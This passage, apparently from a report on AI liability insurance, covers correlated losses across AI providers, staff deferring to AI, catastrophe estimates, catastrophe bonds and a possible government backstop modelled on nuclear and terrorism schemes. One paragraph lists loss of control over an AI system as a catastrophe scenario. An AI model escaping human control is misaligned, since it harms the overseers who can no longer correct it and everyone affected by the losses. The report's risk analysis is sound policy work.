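Three fully independent providers would cut the standard deviation by about 42%. If customers of different providers were still half as correlated as customers of the same one, it would fall by only 18%.

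Research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen suggests that insurers should not assume that clients' risks are independent. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that losses can spread even among clients with different providers, and *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the danger of shared hidden weaknesses. For example, two models might run in the same cloud or reach their tools through the same faulty connector.

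Human review may not prevent these shared losses either. In *The Flattening*, an essay written for a risk prize, Hatmi (2026) argues that employees defer to AI even when it is wrong, which makes their mistakes coincide. If staff at every retailer approve whatever the refund agent proposes, their approval offers little protection against a bad update.

A second provider could protect an individual retailer if it could take over the first provider's work. But a retailer that uses Claude for refunds and ChatGPT for marketing depends on both and has no backup for either. Its domain records look the same as those of a retailer with a real backup. Leung and colleagues suggest a failover test to check whether the second system can do the first one's job.

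### Losses too large for any insurer

Leung and colleagues argue that the risk of a widely used model failing does not meet several conditions for private insurance. The losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and customers would not pay a premium that covered it. Among the 26 policies and exclusions they examined, they found no product that covers such losses across many insured companies.

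The second point needs qualifying, because an insurer can cap its own loss with policy limits. If 10,000 retailers each have a limit of $100,000, the insurer can't owe more than $1 billion. But the retailers or their customers have to bear any losses above those limits.

The best-known estimate for the most extreme events comes from AIUC's report with Trout and colleagues, which considers disasters such as AI-assisted biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over an AI system. According to PYMNTS, the report estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, and that the wider cost could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover, businesses slowed their use of AI and investors pulled out.

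The $100 billion is a scenario, as Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to support it, and it doesn't include how likely such an event is. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual damage would be $100 million, and at 1 in 50 it would be $2 billion. AIUC also benefits when businesses and insurers take AI risk seriously. Still, $100 billion is more than six times the cyber premiums that Guy Carpenter counted, so the event would overwhelm that market even if the figure were several times too high.

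Trout and colleagues think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Even those would leave most of the damage uninsured. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion carries $2 billion of cover, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model causes $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, and it falls on:

- the insurer, for $2 million
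- the developer's owners, for at most $5 million
- everyone else, for at least $93 million.

No premium reflects the part of a loss above the insurer's limit, because the insurer will never have to pay it. A more accurate rating wouldn't change this, since an insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $3 billion or $100 billion.

Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose their value if a specified event occurs. The event has to be something everyone can verify. Outages reported on AI providers' public status pages could meet that requirement, but they might not track losses well, because an outage might cost businesses very little, while a model that misreads returns policies could cost them a great deal without any outage. Leung and colleagues say these bonds don't yet exist for AI because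 there is no accepted event to trigger them.

### The case for and against a government backstop

A government backstop is a promise to pay for losses beyond what private insurers can bear. The United States has two well-known schemes that could serve as templates.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents. Each reactor's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, and the law caps their combined liability at about $16 billion. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. If the government certifies a large attack, it pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, until total insured losses for the year reach $100 billion.

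CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme like Price-Anderson, introduced in stages, to cover catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. Without one, insurers may keep excluding AI, and businesses may avoid useful agents for fear of a disaster they could neither prevent nor insure against. A government would also find it hard to refuse help after a catastrophe, so it does better to agree on the terms beforehand, when it can still charge for coverage and require precautions.

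Moral hazard is the most serious objection, and Leung and colleagues rate it higher for a backstop than for any of the five alternatives they compare. The terrorism scheme is a poor guide because insured landlords have little influence over whether terrorists attack. An AI developer decides how long to test a model before releasing it, and has less reason to wait if taxpayers bear the worst losses. Nuclear operators also influence their own risk, but a federal regulator licenses and inspects every reactor, and each operator pays for the others' accidents. A backstop for AI without similar supervision would be much harder to defend.

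Charging developers would reduce the problem. Retailers have no control over the model, so covering their losses from a faulty update doesn't make the update more likely. The government could cover those losses and collect the money from developers in proportion to how much businesses use their models. But only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, while the United States has more than 90 reactors to share the cost of a nuclear accident. Each developer would have to pay a much larger share, perhaps just after the disaster had ruined one of them.

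A backstop for insurers would also leave out most victims. If insurance covered 10% to 20% of a $100 billion catastrophe, the share Parametrix's figures suggest for the CrowdStrike outage, a scheme like the one for terrorism would apply to only $10 billion to $20 billion. Injured bystanders without insurance would need a separate fund or a successful lawsuit. A liability cap like the nuclear one could leave them worse off by limiting what they could recover, even from a developer that could pay more.

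The government would also have to decide when a group of claims counts as one event, which is usually clear after a bomb attack but would be less clear after thousands of mistaken refunds. Officials would have to separate the retailers that a faulty model had harmed from those that had given their agents bad instructions, which would require records of the model version and instructions each agent was using at the time.
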